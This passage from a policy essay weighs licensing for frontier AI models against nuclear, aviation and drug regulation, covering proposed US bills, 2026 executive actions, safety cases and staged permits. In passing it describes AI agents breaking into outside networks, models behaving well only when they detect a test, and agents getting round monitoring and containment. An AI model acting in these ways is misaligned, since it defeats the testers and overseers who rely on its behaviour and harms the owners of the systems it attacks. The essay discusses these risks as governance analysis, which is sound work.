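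All three industries learned from early failures that society survived. In 1979 an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor core but released little radiation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by changing how operators train. AI regulators can learn from break-ins like July's in the same way, but they could not do so after a true loss of control. They also cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

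An authority that demanded the kind of evidence aviation regulators expect would therefore have to refuse every advanced general-purpose model today. Licensing would amount to a moratorium until researchers could provide better evidence. If the authority accepted weaker evidence, it would be approving models on something like Anthropic's own judgment that the risk is "low". Either choice is defensible, but legislators should make it openly rather than leave it to whoever drafts the application requirements.

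### Proposals for AI licences

Licensing AI was a popular idea in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of ability. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments might need to license the release, and perhaps the development, of the most capable models. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a plan for an independent licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

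In September 2025 the two senators proposed a more modest bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the U.S. Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model, its code and its training data. Anyone who released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. That minimum comes to $365 million a year, about 15% of what the hypothetical developer in earlier examples saves by skipping its precaution.

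The Act would not create a true licence, because it sets no standard that a system must meet before release. The department would test each system and report the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated fully could release the system even if those risks were alarming. The tests would cover "loss-of-control scenarios", which the bill defines so broadly that they include any behaviour contrary to instructions, such as a chatbot writing 200 words when a user asks for 100. This definition does little harm in a programme that collects data, but it would be a poor basis for refusing a licence.

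The threshold is a bigger problem, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below it, according to the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Within 360 days the Secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, so the programme might later lead to licensing. Section 9 of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Blackburn's office, describes a very similar programme in another bill.

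### Licensing without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration began to influence the release of new models without such a statute. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invited developers to give the government access to highly capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that the government could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from Congress.

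Ten days later, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The measure, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, led to the public losing access altogether. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It reportedly got permission for a wide release on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence, and that a president could use it to favour friends or punish critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the system a de facto licence. According to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration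 approves releases.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished its framework in August but had not published it by 13 October. Developers may therefore have to wait for approval without knowing what they must prove. An applicant for a reactor licence can read the rules, attend a hearing and challenge a refusal in court. An AI licensing law would need similar protections, especially because the authority would often have to rely on judgment.

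### Safety cases

A regulator that does not know enough to write detailed rules can ask the applicant for a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must now identify the major hazards on each installation and explain how they control them. Inspectors can look for gaps in the argument as well as broken equipment.

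Suppose the developer in Case B claims that its agent will not break into other firms' computers while doing office work. The developer could support this claim by showing that the agent lacks the skill, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues call these the inability, control and trustworthiness arguments.

An argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. METR accepted Anthropic's "low" rating mainly because of such an argument. Trustworthiness is harder to show, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could produce the same results as one that always behaves well. For a skilled agent, most of the argument must therefore rest on control. The developer can show an inspector which networks the agent can reach, what the monitor records and who can stop a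 task.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had begun by assuming that the plane was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a model that has behaved well for six months. The authority should therefore pay outside experts to look for flaws in the developer's safety case, and give them access to the model.

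### Permission before training and internal use

Many licensing proposals would check a model just before its release, which is too late to prevent an accident during development, such as the July break-in. The Risk Evaluation Act has this weakness because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A developer could therefore use an untested model throughout its company. The developer would have to cooperate with the department from the start of a training run, but would not need permission to begin or continue. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a mostly favourable analysis from a research institute that campaigns against superintelligence, criticises the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use.

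In the older industries, regulation starts before a product goes on sale. American law requires a licence even for a research reactor, and a prototype aircraft needs a special certificate before its first test flight. The FDA controls drug trials partly because of thalidomide, a sedative that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept off the American market. The company that hoped to sell it had already sent samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, and some babies were born with defects as a result. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on testing new drugs in people.

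AI developers could similarly need a permit at each stage.

| Permit for | What the developer would have to show | Accident it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Secure premises, records of chip use, and set points at which to pause and test the model | A model gains a dangerous ability and nobody looks for it |
| Hazardous tests | No route to outside networks, and staff who can stop the test at once | A repeat of the July break-in |
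| Internal use | Limits on what the model can reach or change, and independent monitoring | An agent attacks its own developer's systems |
| Release | A safety case for the intended uses, and a way to withdraw the model | Case B |
| A major upgrade | New tests of the whole model, including abilities the developer did not mean to change | Case C |

A permit to train a model could not require proof that the finished model would be safe, because the model would not exist yet. It would resemble a reactor construction permit, which allows the builder to start building the plant but not to operate it. The draft *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would at least provide for federal oversight of development as well as deployment.

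Developers change their models too often for regulators to fully review every change. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and once the FDA has approved that plan, it can make those changes without a new application. This would suit small improvements to a general-purpose model, but not an unexpected ability like the one in Case C. A developer that found such an ability would have to stop and apply again, but if competent testing did not reveal it, the upgrade could still get its permit.

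In Case A, a developer who wants to seize power would probably lie to the authority or not apply. Licensing still helps, because inspectors who found an unlicensed training run could shut it down without proving what it was for. A government that built such a system might exempt its own laboratory.

Licences for individual systems would not prevent the failure in Case D, where several firms' systems interact. Aviation handles one such problem with warning systems that communicate when two airliners are about to collide, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. An AI authority could similarly make a common protocol a condition of every licence, such as a signal that makes all purchasing agents pause when prices move too fast, but it would first have to foresee the interaction.

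### Objections to licensing AI

Licences can protect established companies from competition. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, and the trials cost far more. When OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for AI licences in 2023, critics suspected that the company wanted to keep rivals out. A threshold that covers only the largest training runs would spare most small firms, because those runs already cost far more than an application would. But the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, and the cost of a licence would then matter more to the firms it covered. Publishers of freely downloadable models would also struggle to meet a licence condition that required them to be able to withdraw a model.

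An overcautious authority can also do harm. The NRC approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. Weak demand and high building costs explain much of this, but critics also blame slow and expensive licensing, and some of the coal plants that ran instead polluted the air. Officials have an incentive to be overcautious because they are blamed for accidents they allowed but seldom for benefits they delayed. Deadlines are one remedy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A deadline helps only if the authority can refuse an application that is still inadequate when time runs out.

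Industry may also capture its regulator, as the 737 MAX showed. An AI authority would depend even more on the companies, because they have most of the experts, the chips and the information about their models. The changes Congress made after the crashes suggest some defences. Officials should choose which company employees act for them, and the company should face penalties for pressuring those employees. The authority should also judge some matters itself, such as how severe a failure would be. The risk of capture is not a reason to prefer self-assessment, because the company then makes the whole decision.

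Governments already have some expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and METR has shown that a small outside team can find weaknesses in a developer's argument. An authority could pay competitive salaries from licence fees, as the NRC does for most of its budget, but it would then depend financially on the firms it judges. The institute's July incident showed that state testers would need permits too.

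The most serious objection is that the authority would be licensing models that no one can verify are safe. A licence could make an unsafe model look safe, and customers might then take fewer precautions. Supporters of a moratorium reply that, in that case, no one should get a licence. That is consistent with how reactor and drug licensing work, but it would halt an industry that hundreds of millions of people already rely on.

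The authority could instead license the precautions around a model, which it can check. It cannot establish what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried, but it can establish whether a test network has a route to the internet, whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts and whether the staff can shut the system down within a minute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that it is possible to limit how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models in ways that independent auditors can verify. A licence based on precautions would not guarantee anything about the model itself. It would protect well against an agent that the precautions can contain, but less and less as models become better at getting round them.
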